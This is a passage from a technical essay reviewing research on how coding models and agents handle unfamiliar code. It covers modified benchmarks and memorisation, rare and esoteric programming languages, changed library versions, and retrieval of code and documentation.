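Qin and colleagues ran each original task four times and each modified task twice. Having fewer runs makes the second column less precise but doesn't bias it downward. They suggest that the models have overfitted to the benchmark, which may have happened without training on its solutions. A developer could also raise a model's score by training it on many generated tasks similar to the benchmark's, or by tuning it to give the kind of answer that passes the tests, without improving its general ability as much.

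A remembered fix is still correct in SchrodingerRepo once the model finds where to put it, but in MaxxBench the solution to the original task may be wrong. A model that recalls that solution has to notice the new requirement and depart from what it knows, as with the Python functions whose names had been swapped. MaxxBench therefore tests whether an agent can adapt a known solution, which is useful when someone wants something slightly unusual. A low score doesn't show that the agent couldn't handle the same request in a project it had never seen.

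### Whether the modified tasks are harder

Added difficulty could explain the drops without any memorisation. Suppose a change only adds one requirement to a task. If Kimi K3.1 Pro met that requirement 81% of the time, independently of everything else, its score would fall from 83.8% to 68.0%. A rate of 82% would explain DeepSeek's drop. Agents often overlook single requirements, as Datacurve found with Claude models on the original tasks, and missing one is enough to fail. In the DeepSWE runs described in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, the median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the new feature.

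Agents fail a seemingly easy requirement for lower-case filenames in one attempt in five, perhaps because it conflicts with the project's conventions and they follow the surrounding code instead. If so, they are failing to override context, which could happen even in a project the model had never trained on.

Changes to the starting code can also lower scores for reasons other than memorization. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, gave agents the same tasks with the same tests, starting either from code written by the project's developers or from the agent's own earlier changes. Across 1,996 pairs of runs, the share of tasks solved was 5.6 percentage points lower when agents started from their own code. Two thirds of those starting points already failed some earlier test. The developers' code was public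 and may also have been more familiar, but the inherited faults are a more obvious cause.

Other benchmarks control the changes more tightly. *SWE-Residual* (2026) describes a set of 90 DeepSWE tasks in which an agent inherits another agent's work. The request and tests are unchanged, so any difference must come from the starting code. The inherited work typically adds 1,164 lines across nine files, and in just over half the cases only one to three tests still fail. This design avoids extra requirements, but it greatly changes how much work is left. *SWE-Shift* (2026) requires that a change made partway through a task matter to that task and leave the agent able to complete it. These conditions are sensible, but a change that meets both can still make the task harder.

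The failed runs could answer part of the question. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) describes an experiment that renames up to 19 symbols in a library and sorts what the agent writes into four groups: only the new name, only the old name, both, or some other name. Sorting MaxxBench failures in a similar way would distinguish an agent that submits the original solution from one that makes an unrelated mistake. Submitting the original solution doesn't always show that the agent remembered it, since it may also be the obvious choice. But if a model reproduced an arbitrary detail from the original task after the instructions had changed it, memory would be hard to rule out. In SchrodingerRepo, the equivalent would be an agent searching for `QuerySet` in a repository where it had seen only `LedgerSuite`.

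A simpler check is to give both versions of the MaxxBench tasks to a model released before DeepSWE came out in May 2026, such as GPT-5.5. If its score also fell by about 15 points on the modified tasks, the drop would probably be because those tasks are harder. If it fell by 3 or 4 points, overfitting would be a much more likely explanation for the larger drops in newer models.

### Crossing old and new tasks with original and altered forms

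The control in SchrodingerRepo already points to a better design. It tests one model on old and new tasks, each in original and altered form, which gives four scores. The effect of familiarity is the extra harm that the alteration does to old tasks:

familiarity effect = (old original − old altered) − (new original − new altered)

When the tasks were altered, GPT-5.4-mini's score fell from 46.8% to 35.6% on the old tasks and stayed at 17.27% on the new ones, a difference of 11.2 points between the two changes. Subtracting the change on new tasks removes the difficulty that the alteration adds for any reader, provided that it adds as much to new tasks as to old ones. That is hard to believe when the model solves nearly half of the old tasks and about a sixth of the new ones.

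A stronger version would match the old and new tasks in advance by project size, fix size and the time a skilled programmer needs. It would also need far more tasks. If altering a repository changed the result on a quarter of the tasks, in either direction, the test would need about 400 old and 400 new tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect. Running each task several times would reduce that number somewhat.

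Splitting the new tasks by project age would then help distinguish between explanations that a single drop in performance can't separate. Each row below shows the expected effect of renaming if it removed only one kind of help.

| What renaming removes | Old tasks, old projects | New tasks, old projects | New tasks, new projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of the particular fix | Score falls | No change | No change |
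| Knowledge of the project | Score falls | Score falls | No change |
| Information in the names | Score falls | Score falls | Score falls |

All three probably contribute, and the sizes of the drops would show how much each one matters. The last column is the most relevant to a private codebase. If well-chosen names help even there, developers should keep them because they are informative, whether or not they resemble the training data.

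For changes like those in MaxxBench, the main obstacle is that the two versions of a task may differ in difficulty. To address this, a benchmark's makers could write two versions of every task, publish one at random, and keep the other private. Neither set would be harder on average. If later models did consistently better on the published versions, exposure to them would be the only likely reason.

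## Rare programming languages and changed library versions

An agent working in a disguised repository still writes Python. In another programming language, every line of the answer looks different, and if that language is rare, the model may have trained on very little similar code.

### From common languages to less common ones

*MultiPL-E* (Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues, 2022) translated HumanEval and MBPP from Python into 18 other languages. For each language, a small program converted the tests, the line that names the function and its arguments, and some terms in the description. For example, a Python "list" became a JavaScript "array". The model then wrote the rest of the function, so the researchers didn't have to translate any solutions.

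Researchers sorted programming languages into four classes using each one's share of GitHub activity and its rank in the TIOBE index, which estimates popularity. On the HumanEval problems, a 2022 version of Codex did statistically significantly better in the most popular class than in each of the other three. But popularity and perplexity both poorly predicted Codex's score in individual languages. Lua accounted for only 0.2% of GitHub activity, yet Codex scored above 40% in it, not far below its 45.9% in Python. Codex also scored above 40% in Rust and Scala, which each accounted for less than 2%.

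Similarity between languages probably explains some of this. The last stage of CodeGen's training covered six languages, including JavaScript but not TypeScript. CodeGen still did almost as well on the MBPP problems in TypeScript as in JavaScript, although someone judging only by the number of TypeScript files in that stage would have expected it to fail.

The prompt can also account for part of a gap in scores between languages. Perl functions receive all their arguments in a single list, so the translated prompts began with lines that gave each argument a name. Without those lines, Codex's score in Perl fell by 8 points.

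Later models still do better on average in Python than in other languages, even widely used ones. *Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 open models on the same programming-contest problems in 12 languages. The problems dated from February to May 2025, to limit contamination. The average score was 48.2% in Python, about 44% in Java and C++, and below 29% in Scala. Scores in the other languages were mostly between 33% and 39%. The table shows five of the models.

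| Model | Python | C++ | JavaScript | TypeScript | Rust | Scala |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (medium effort) | 71.1% | 72.3% | 70.5% | 70.3% | 70.5% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 74.0% | 75.8% | 67.0% | 62.5% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 66.3% | 68.0% | 64.6% | 58.9% | 63.1% | 62.3% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 64.4% | 44.2% | 10.8% | 10.5% | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 27.5% | 26.9% | 6.3% | 28.8% | 24.7% | 24.5% |

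GPT-OSS-120B did as well in Rust as in Python, while OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B fell from 64.4% in Python to 2.8% in Rust. Ivanova and colleagues say the Nemotron model was not explicitly trained in multiple languages. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which is the same size, was far weaker than Nemotron in Python but solved almost nine times as many Rust problems. All these developers had access to the same public Rust code, so the differences probably come from what each chose to train on. A language's popularity on the web is therefore a poor predictor of how well a particular model will handle it.

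Some of the gaps may have causes other than knowledge of the language. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 28.8% in TypeScript but 6.3% in JavaScript, although the two languages are closely related. It probably had trouble with something narrower in JavaScript, such as reading the input, which every program had to do in a fixed format. The study also left out the leading commercial models, so it doesn't show how large the gap is for them.

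### Languages that are rare and hard

None of the languages in *Multi-LCB* is truly rare. Sharma and Chopra's *EsoLang-Bench* tests models on five that are: Brainfuck, Befunge-98, Whitespace, Shakespeare and Unlambda. An Unlambda program has no variables and consists entirely of functions applied to other functions. The benchmark's May 2026 revision has 80 problems, from adding two integers to converting Roman numerals. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all of them in Python and in JavaScript, and Kimi K2.5 missed only one in each.

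The top score in the five esoteric languages was 11.2%. GPT-5.4 reached it by solving nine problems in Befunge-98, with up to five rounds of feedback from the interpreter, the program that runs the code. No model solved a problem outside the easiest quarter, although every prompt included documentation for the language. One of the researchers had used the same documentation to write working solutions to most of the problems.

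Adding three solved examples to the prompt hardly helped. Sharma and Chopra report an average gain of 0.8 points, but the scores in their tables imply about 0.25. According to an appendix, the examples were problems from the benchmark, so a model could have scored 3.8% just by copying them. Yet with the examples in its prompt, GPT-5.4 solved only two problems in Brainfuck and none in Whitespace. Unless the researchers left out an example when testing that same problem, something more basic than weak reasoning must have kept the scores low.

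Examples can help much more in a language that resembles a familiar one. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* reports that adding verified solutions to the prompt raised accuracy from 16.67% to 30.82% in Pyth, and from 51% to 65% in Minipy on a different set of problems. Sharma and Chopra note that both languages derive from Python, so a model can relate the new notation to code like that in its training data. The examples were also chosen to resemble each problem, whereas EsoLang-Bench used the same three simple programs for every problem in a language.

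GPT-5.4 made different kinds of errors in different languages. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, 15% to 20% of its attempts had syntax errors, and 35% to 60% ran but gave the wrong answer. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70% to 100% of its attempts failed before they could run. Its Whitespace programs often contained English sentences and other visible text, even when the prompt forbade it.

Sharma and Chopra attribute the split to rarity. They think models haven't learned the syntax of the rarest languages, but can write valid code in the others without being able to express the algorithm. But Befunge-98 has fewer tagged GitHub repositories than Whitespace, so the split doesn't follow rarity exactly. The strictness of each language's grammar may matter more. Brainfuck ignores every character that isn't a command and rejects a program only if its brackets don't match, so invalid programs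 are hard to write. A Shakespeare program, by contrast, has to introduce the characters in its play and bring them on stage before they can speak.

The size of the drop from Python is also hard to interpret because the languages are designed to be difficult. Sharma and Chopra argue that difficulty can't be the main cause, since AI systems have solved olympiad mathematics problems and models do well in less common mainstream languages such as Rust. Neither comparison rules out difficulty, because proving a theorem doesn't involve counting hundreds of pointer movements, and Rust has variables and functions that Brainfuck lacks. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that isolating the effect of rarity would take a controlled experiment, such as inventing a small language and varying how much of it a model trains on.

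### How agents solved the same problems

In June 2026, Sharma and colleagues reported results for six coding agents on the same 80 problems in four of the languages, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. The agents could run programs as often as they liked, keep their files from one problem to the next, and submit to the hidden tests up to three times per problem. Two of the models had also been in the earlier study, so the table compares each one's best score there with its score as an agent.

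| Language | GPT-5.4, prompting | GPT-5.4, agent | Kimi K2.5, prompting | Kimi K2.5, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 6.2% | 98.8% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Befunge-98 | 11.2% | 100% | 2.5% | 6.3% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 100% | 0% | 31.3% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 100% | 1.2% | 2.5% |

As agents, GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7% over the four languages and Kimi K2.5 averaged 11.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also solved every problem in Whitespace, where no model had solved any in the earlier study. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 were less than two points apart. Their gap on the four languages may partly reflect a difference in version, since the published settings list the Kimi model as `kimi-k2-thinking`.

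In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents usually wrote Python programs to generate their code, a method Sharma and colleagues call metaprogramming. The prompt did not suggest this method. Opus 4.6 first wrote Brainfuck by hand and solved the first three problems that way, but its program for adding two integers failed.

That problem is surprisingly hard in Brainfuck. A memory cell holds a number from 0 to 255, and input arrives one character at a time, so the program has to assemble numbers from their digits, handle minus signs and carries, and turn the result back into characters. Opus's handwritten attempt, which was 1,884 characters long, failed. Opus then wrote a Python library for generating Brainfuck and used it to produce a 24,500-character program, which passed. It kept using the library for the rest of the session.

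A much smaller library shows the idea:

```python
class BF:
    def __init__(self):
        self.code, self.pos = "", 0

    def goto(self, cell):
        step = cell - self.pos
        self.code += ">" * step + "<" * -step
        self.pos = cell

    def move(self, src, dst):       # add src to dst and empty src
        self.goto(src); self.code += "[-"
        self.goto(dst); self.code += "+"
        self.goto(src); self.code += "]"

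bf = BF()
bf.move(3, 0)
print(bf.code)                      # >>>[-<<<+>>>]
```

The printed Brainfuck goes to cell 3, then repeatedly subtracts one there and adds one to cell 0 until cell 3 reaches zero. In handwritten code, the programmer has to count every arrow, and storing one more value can make many of the counts wrong. The Python program tracks the position instead. If the agent rearranges the cells, it changes a few numbers in the Python and generates the Brainfuck again.

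For Whitespace, the strong agents instead wrote a small assembler before attempting the first problem. It turns readable commands such as `push` and `add` into the right spaces, tabs and line breaks. The models in the earlier study had to produce those invisible characters themselves and never managed it.

To find out how much metaprogramming contributed, Sharma and colleagues banned it. In Brainfuck, Opus 4.6 then solved 27 of the 80 problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 instead of 79. To enforce the ban, the researchers also removed the agents' command-line access, so losing other tools may have caused part of the drop. Metaprogramming also worked with generators written in languages other than Python. The two agents solved 63 and 77 problems with JavaScript, and 55 and 79 with Rust.

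### Advice or working code

The weaker agents might not have thought of writing a generator. Sharma and colleagues tested this by giving three of them a written summary of Opus's strategy, which was to treat Python as a compiler, store numbers as separate digits, and correct the generator instead of patching its output. In another condition, the agents also got a folder of helper code that contained no solutions to the problems. The table shows how many of the 80 problems each agent solved.

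| Agent | Language | Alone | With advice | With advice and helper code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Advice alone made almost no difference. With the helper code, Sonnet solved as many Brainfuck problems as Opus did. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could evidently use the strategy but couldn't build reliable tools for it, while Haiku couldn't use the tools even when it had them. This suggests that a small working library could help an agent write code in a private language much more than a page of tips would.

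The Befunge-98 result is harder to explain because the folder for that language contained only a simulator for testing programs, and the agents could already run their programs locally. Perhaps a simulator they could read and modify helped them see what each command did.

### Overcoming unfamiliarity or avoiding it

These results could mean that agents overcome unfamiliarity. A generator works only if it follows the rules of the target language, so an agent has to know exactly what each Brainfuck command does. The agents also improved without generators. GPT-5.4 solved 29 Brainfuck problems this way, compared with at most 5 in the earlier study. Shakespeare is the rarest of the languages by repository count, but its programs are structured enough that the strong agents could write them directly, and GPT-5.4 solved all 80 problems.

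These results could also mean that agents avoid the unfamiliar part by turning it into a Python problem. GPT-5.4 solved 50 fewer Brainfuck problems when metaprogramming was banned, as we'd expect if most of its success came from Python. In that case, the view that models write code best when the input resembles their training data would still hold for code they write directly.

Both explanations are probably right to some extent, and the difference matters to users. If a company only needs valid files in its private configuration language, a generator may be enough. But if its engineers have to read and edit the files, something like the 24,500-character program for adding two integers would be useless. The hidden tests checked only what each program printed, so these experiments don't show whether agents can write maintainable code in an unfamiliar language.

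We also can't attribute GPT-5.4's jump to any single change between the two studies. The agents could choose their own tests, reuse earlier work, and submit more than once, and they ran inside products with their own built-in instructions. When Sharma and colleagues allowed only three local runs and one submission per problem, all scores fell. But unlimited runs weren't enough on their own. Opus 4.6 solved more problems as the limit on local runs rose, while Haiku 4.5 stayed near the bottom even without a limit.

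Even a human expert would want a program to generate Brainfuck code, so a rare but easy language would be a better test of familiarity. It could be Python with different keywords and punctuation, which would keep each program about as long and complicated. If agents still preferred to write ordinary Python and convert it, unfamiliar notation would be the likely reason.

### Code for a particular library version

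Several years of public code include many versions of popular libraries. A model trained on that code may have plenty of examples of a changed library, but for the wrong version, so the problem is usually not a lack of data.

Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025), in *GitChameleon 2.0*, wrote 328 Python problems about changes in 26 libraries. Each problem states the version to use, and the tests run with exactly that version. One asks for a violin plot, a kind of chart, with its smoothing bandwidth scaled to 1.5, using version 0.13.0 of the plotting library seaborn:

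```python
sns.violinplot(x='x', y='y', data=data, bw=1.5)         # GPT-4o-mini
sns.violinplot(x='x', y='y', data=data, bw_adjust=1.5)  # for 0.13.0
```

GPT-4o-mini used an argument that seaborn's developers had deprecated, or marked for removal, and the test rejected the answer. Most of the library versions in the benchmark came out between 2021 and 2023, early enough to be in most of the models' training data. Yet leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved only about half the problems.

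Step-by-step reasoning didn't reliably help. It raised o3-mini's score from 45.1% to 50.9% but lowered o1's from 51.2% to 41.2%. Reasoning had recovered much of the lost accuracy on short programs with changed names because the model could work out the answer from the code in front of it, but a model can't work out by reasoning what name seaborn's developers chose for an argument.

These models are now old, but newer ones have a similar weakness. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 29 versions of the scientific libraries PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. It compared functions that stayed the same across all versions with functions that developers had added, changed or removed. The models had to fill in missing calls in real code, name a function from its description, or recall its arguments. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 to 10 points lower on the changing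 functions.

The gap was small for old versions and grew towards the newest ones. Cipollone and colleagues found that a model's training cutoff didn't explain this. The amount of available code might explain it, since a function from 2018 has had much more time to spread through public repositories than one from 2024, even if both came out before the cutoff. That would fit the closeness view well. Larger models in the Qwen3.5 family did better overall, but their scores fell just as steeply towards recent versions.

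More surprisingly, stating the required version in the prompt made no measurable difference in any model family. The Bayesian argument may explain this. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of the relevant training code uses an old function argument and 10% uses its replacement, so the odds favour the old one by 9 to 1. If the version number is only twice as likely to appear with the new argument as with the old one, stating it lowers the odds to 4.5 to 1, and the old argument still has a probability of 0.82. The evidence may be that weak in practice, because projects usually list library versions in a separate file, not next to each call.

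The models seldom invented functions. Most often they chose a real function from the right library, but not the required one. Some of their wrong arguments would have been correct in another version of the library. Cipollone and colleagues counted a function as correct only if its name matched the original, so they may have rejected some alternatives that worked. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) describes a stricter approach that runs each program under an old and a new version of the library and discards any task whose generated solution works in both.

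### Old habits and new functions

A model's habits can also determine which language or library it uses. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) asked models to start projects for which fast languages such as C++ and Rust would be the best choice. Python was still the most used language in 23 of 40 cases. This could come from the amount of Python in pretraining or from post-training that rewards it. Either way, a user can override the preference by naming a language, but naming a library version doesn't reliably produce code for that version.

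*Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) reports that earlier researchers attributed models' use of deprecated functions mainly to old training data. Training on newer data can correct the use of a particular deprecated function, but libraries keep changing after the data is collected. *Generative Compilation* (2026) describes a set of 30 Rust projects that depend on such later changes. In these projects, information about the new functions has to come from the prompt or from error messages.

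When a prompt describes a new function, a model may ignore the description and write the old code, or it may try to use the function and get the details wrong. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) separates these failures by first counting the programs that try to use the update, then running each program with the library version that introduced the change. Programs that ignore the update suggest that the model's earlier training outweighs the prompt, while failed attempts suggest that the model needs better information or more training on the new function.

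Running the code often exposes an outdated call. When Misra and colleagues showed models the error from a failed test and let them try again, most gained between 15 and 25 points. GPT-4.1-nano, one of the weakest models on its first attempt, rose from 33.8% to 67.7% and passed the full-sized GPT-4.1. Some error messages made the correction easy, such as the one in the seaborn problem, which identified `bw` as the problem and listed both replacements. Ordinary error messages are often less helpful, so these gains may be larger than a developer would see.

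Cipollone and colleagues tested models without tools, but they argue that their results matter for agents too. An agent looks up documentation only when something suggests that its existing knowledge may be wrong, and an outdated call may run without error. For example, if a new version changes a function's default setting, code written for the old version could produce slightly different numbers without crashing. The project's tests would catch the mistake only if they checked those numbers.

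## Whether retrieved code and documentation close the gap

Retrieval means searching for relevant code or documentation and giving the results to the model. It might supply facts that are missing from the model's weights, such as the name of a private function, which the model can't work out by reasoning. It might also make the model more likely to use the right function when it knows that function but favours a more common one.

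### Mixing retrieved text into a prediction

The simplest kind of retrieval changes only the probabilities of the next token. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, went through a collection of text and stored two things for every position: a list of numbers representing the preceding context, and the token that came next. When their model has to predict a token, a search finds the 1,024 stored contexts most like the current one, known as its nearest neighbours. The tokens that followed those contexts get a probability, p_kNN, with closer contexts counting for more. The final prediction is a weighted average of this and the model's own probability, p_LM:

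p = λ p_kNN + (1 − λ) p_LM

Suppose, with invented figures, that the next token should be the name of a private function. The model gives it a probability of 0.02, and the retrieved neighbours give it 0.8. If the neighbours have a weight of λ = 0.25, the combined probability is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.215, more than ten times the model's own figure. But if the model gives a well-known public function 0.6 and the neighbours give it nothing, the public function is still more probable, at 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45. The private name becomes the more probable of the two only when λ is above about 0.42.

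The best weight for retrieval depends on how far the test text is from the training data. Khandelwal and colleagues found that 0.25 worked best for a model trained and tested on Wikipedia, and 0.65 for a Wikipedia model tested on books. Retrieving from other books lowered the second model's perplexity from 34.84 to 20.47, while a model trained on books reached 11.89. Retrieval closed about half the gap in loss. It helped most with names, facts and sentences that nearly matched a stored one.

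Nearest-neighbour retrieval still depends on what the model learned in training, because the search can only match contexts that the model represents as similar. Using an n-gram model in place of the neighbours improved perplexity on Wikipedia by only 0.2 over the language model alone.

### Searching with a first draft

Most coding tools put the retrieved text in the prompt instead, so nobody sets λ and the model itself determines how much the text counts. The tool also has to decide what to search for, which is awkward when the code it wants to match doesn't exist yet. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *RepoCoder*, dealt with this by searching twice. Take the private `ledger` library from the earlier example, and suppose a model has to finish a function called `invoice_total`:

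1. The tool searches the repository for code like the lines already written. It finds other functions about invoices, none of which add anything up.
2. The model drafts `return ledger.sum(prices)`. The function `ledger.sum` doesn't exist, but the guess is sensible.
3. The tool searches again, using the draft as well. The words `ledger` and `prices` now lead it to `ledger.fold(prices, ledger.ADD)` in another file.
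4. The model rewrites the line with the correct call.

The tests used projects created after the models' training data ended. GPT-3.5 completed 23.3% of function bodies correctly when it saw only the open file, 38.3% after one search, and 42.6% after a second search that used its first draft as the query. Searching with the opening lines of the correct answer instead of the draft also gave 42.6%. Third and fourth searches brought no further gain.

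Retrieved context also let a small model outperform a much larger one. With two searches, a CodeGen model with 350 million parameters completed 43.1% of single lines exactly, compared with 40.6% for GPT-3.5 without retrieval. But RepoCoder searches for code similar to the code to be written, so it helps little in a project where few passages are alike. In one project, two searches raised GPT-3.5's score from 31.8% to 36.4%, a gain of one function out of 22.

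### Moving to another project or organisation

In *Exploring Distributional Shifts in Large Language Models for Code Analysis*, Arakelyan, Das and colleagues (2023) measured how much models' performance depends on where code comes from. They grouped JavaScript functions by organisation, project and folder, and asked models to write functions from unfamiliar groups. The prompt contained eight examples, taken from random other groups, from the same group, or from a search of other organisations' code for the functions most like the one requested. The table shows Codex's average scores on CodeBLEU, which measures how closely generated code resembles a reference. The last column combines two of their published results.

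| Unfamiliar | No examples | Random examples | Same group | Retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | 5.8 | 16.8 | 23.9 | 27.9 |
| Project | 5.7 | 17.5 | 24.6 | 28.4 |
| Folder | 5.5 | 16.8 | 25.7 | 26.5 |

Examples from the same group raised scores by 7 to 9 points over random ones, a measure of how much the shift had lowered performance. Retrieved examples raised scores slightly more, even though they came from other organisations, so the function of the example code evidently mattered more than its origin. When the researchers instead drew examples from a pool retrieved for the whole group, without matching them to the particular function, scores fell by 7 to 8 points.

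However, CodeBLEU measures resemblance to reference code, so a model could score higher by copying the phrasing of a similar function without writing a working program. The results also varied by model. Fine-tuning CodeT5 on examples from the same group made little difference to its code, though it helped a lot with summaries. Retrieved examples helped CodeT5 less when they came from a different dataset, even though both datasets consisted of GitHub code.

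### Real and ideal retrieval

A system can fail because it didn't find the right text or because the model didn't use it properly. Wang, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *CodeRAG-Bench*, separated these causes by testing models with no retrieved text, with real search results, and with documents that people had checked or that came from the known solution. The middle column below gives the best of five search methods, so it slightly overstates how well real retrieval works.

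| Model and task | No retrieval | Real retrieval | Ideal documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, fixing bugs in SWE-bench Lite | 2.3% | 21.7% | 30.7% |
| GPT-3.5, completing functions in a repository | 23.9% | 49.6% | 39.1% |
| GPT-3.5, using rare Python libraries | 17.2% | 24.1% | 24.1% |
| GPT-3.5, using common data-science libraries | 43.7% | 37.4% | 42.9% |

The gain on bugs is large partly because, without retrieval, the model was given none of the code it had to fix. In the second row, real retrieval beat the "ideal" documents, probably because the search returned more of the surrounding code than those short snippets contained.

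The last two rows fit the closeness view. Documentation helped with rare libraries but not with common ones, which the models probably knew already. Judging by the percentages, though, the rare-library test had only 29 problems, and GPT-3.5 solved just two more of them. The results across models are more convincing, since eight of the ten improved on these problems with ideal documents and none got worse.

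Having the right text in the prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. For HumanEval, the ideal document to retrieve for each problem was its own solution. Adding it to the prompt raised the 7-billion-parameter StarCoder2's score from 31.7% to 94.5%. Command-R's score rose only from 43.3% to 51.2%, although its developers had designed it to work with retrieved text.

### Private libraries

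Code for a private library is a better test of whether documentation can replace training. Researchers rarely have access to private libraries, so Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To See is Not to Master*, wrote tasks for two public ones released in 2024, which their models were unlikely to know. These were ndonnx, which does calculations on arrays of numbers, and numba-cuda, which is used to program graphics processors. When the prompt described every function a task needed, DeepSeek-V3's pass rate rose from 27.2% to 37.9% with ndonnx and from 30.0% to 39.0% with numba-cuda.

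*Learning from Execution* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added real searches to the comparison. The ranges below cover three search methods. The last column shows results for a system that also keeps notes from its earlier attempts, paired with the search method that worked best with it.

| Model and library | No documentation | Real retrieval | Ideal documentation | Retrieval with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
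| GLM-4-Plus, ndonnx | 34.9% | 26.6–34.9% | 56.2% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, ndonnx | 24.3% | 18.9–32.5% | 51.5% | 62.7% |
| GLM-4-Plus, numba-cuda | 52.4% | 49.2–54.6% | 56.7% | 71.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, numba-cuda | 52.9% | 49.7–54.6% | 53.5% | 68.5% |

With ndonnx, ideal documentation added 21 to 27 points, but real retrieval added at most 8 and sometimes lowered scores, so finding the right pages was a large part of the problem. Each task needed more than four functions on average and the search usually returned five results, which left little room for a wrong one. With numba-cuda, even ideal documentation hardly helped, because many tasks looked like ordinary graphics programming and their starter code contained strong hints.

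The scores without documentation also overstate how well the models could use the libraries. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that models solved some tasks by writing all the code themselves instead of calling the library.

Several of the errors that remained with ideal documentation look like habits from NumPy, the most common Python library for arrays. One task needed a fallback value wherever a division would have zero underneath. The documentation listed three arguments for `where`, but the model supplied one:

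```python
zero = ndx.where(y == 0)                        # valid in NumPy, fails here
safe = ndx.where(y == 0, fallback, quotient)    # what the documentation describes
```

Another model applied `len` to an ndonnx array and then called a function named `average`. Both work in NumPy but failed in ndonnx. The Bayesian argument about common answers predicts this kind of mistake, since the new library's names and purpose resemble those of a much more familiar one. Other errors had less to do with the library. One model had to scale each row to a given mean but used the row's sum as if it were the mean.

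### Learning a library by using it

The notes in the last column come from running code. After each attempt, Li and colleagues' system records a working call for each function, warnings about past mistakes, and pairs of functions that worked together. One note was an instruction to convert raw input into an ndonnx array before comparing it with anything, which a model with only the documentation had failed to do. The notes raised pass rates by an average of 18 points across all the models and search methods.

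The system learns from test results whether each attempt succeeded, an advantage a developer might not have. It also stores whole solutions and shows them to the model when a similar task comes up. For the small Llama 3.1 model on numba-cuda, removing these task-level notes cut the score from 46.0% to 15.9%, so much of the model's gain probably came from adapting earlier answers. GLM-4-Plus depended more on the notes about single functions. Without them, its score with ndonnx fell from 52.7% to 41.4% under the simplest search method.

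Zhang, Li and colleagues instead trained models on the new library. There was no existing code to train on, so they had a model write practice tasks and solutions from the documentation. When DeepSeek-V3 wrote 200 such examples with the full documentation in its prompt, 46% had obvious errors when run. To get better examples, the researchers' system builds up from simple tasks to harder ones and discards examples that fail its checks. Fine-tuning on the remaining examples raised scores by 14 to 32 points over the same models without documentation.

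So training on a library can teach a model things that reading the library's documentation doesn't, as the closeness view predicts. But that training drew only on the documentation and on running programs, and an agent has access to both. The models in these two studies are also well behind today's best, which may make fewer mistakes with the same documentation.

### Documentation for a changed library

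Cipollone and colleagues found that, for libraries that change between versions, adding the right documentation to the prompt made the model 10 to 20 points more accurate at filling in a missing function call. They had removed the function's name from the documentation, so the model still had to recall it. Much of the gain must therefore have come from clarifying which function the programmer wanted. Documentation that included the name would presumably help more.

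Documentation may be missing or describe the wrong version. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* describes CrossCoder, a system that avoids this by reading the source code of the library versions a project has installed. It links the project's files, classes and functions to those in the libraries. The model first writes a plan that names the components it is likely to use, and CrossCoder then retrieves them along with others they call or inherit from. When library versions changed, CrossCoder did better than retrieving official documentation. On ordinary repository tasks, models with 20 billion parameters using CrossCoder matched or beat models with 120 billion using conventional retrieval.

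### How retrieval does harm

Irrelevant retrieved text can make a model score lower than it would with no retrieval. Every search method that Wang and colleagues tried lowered GPT-3.5's score on the common data-science libraries by at least 6 points, while the ideal documents lowered it by less than one. Adding text from outside a project can also reduce the benefit of retrieving code from inside it. GPT-4o completed 32.4% of functions in a repository with no retrieval and 62.2% with code from the same repository, but only 54.2% when the prompt also included tutorials, forum posts and other outside material.

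Long documents can lower accuracy even more. StarCoder2 solved 31.7% of HumanEval problems with no documents, but only 3.7% when given complete GitHub files, which average about 5,000 tokens. With just the opening part of each file, it solved 30.5%, still no better than with no documents. Newer models handle long inputs much better, so losses as large as those from complete files are unlikely today.

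Code that nearly matches the request carries a different risk, because the closer the match, the more likely a model is to copy the part that should change. Suppose a project has a function that exports orders and skips any without a date, and a programmer asks for a similar export that keeps them. A similarity search will rank the old function first, and a model that copies it too closely will drop the undated orders. Similar insecure code had this kind of effect in the *A.S.E 2.0* security experiments. On benchmarks, a near match can instead help the model. Many of the forum posts that Wang and colleagues retrieved for HumanEval discussed the same problem and could give away the answer.

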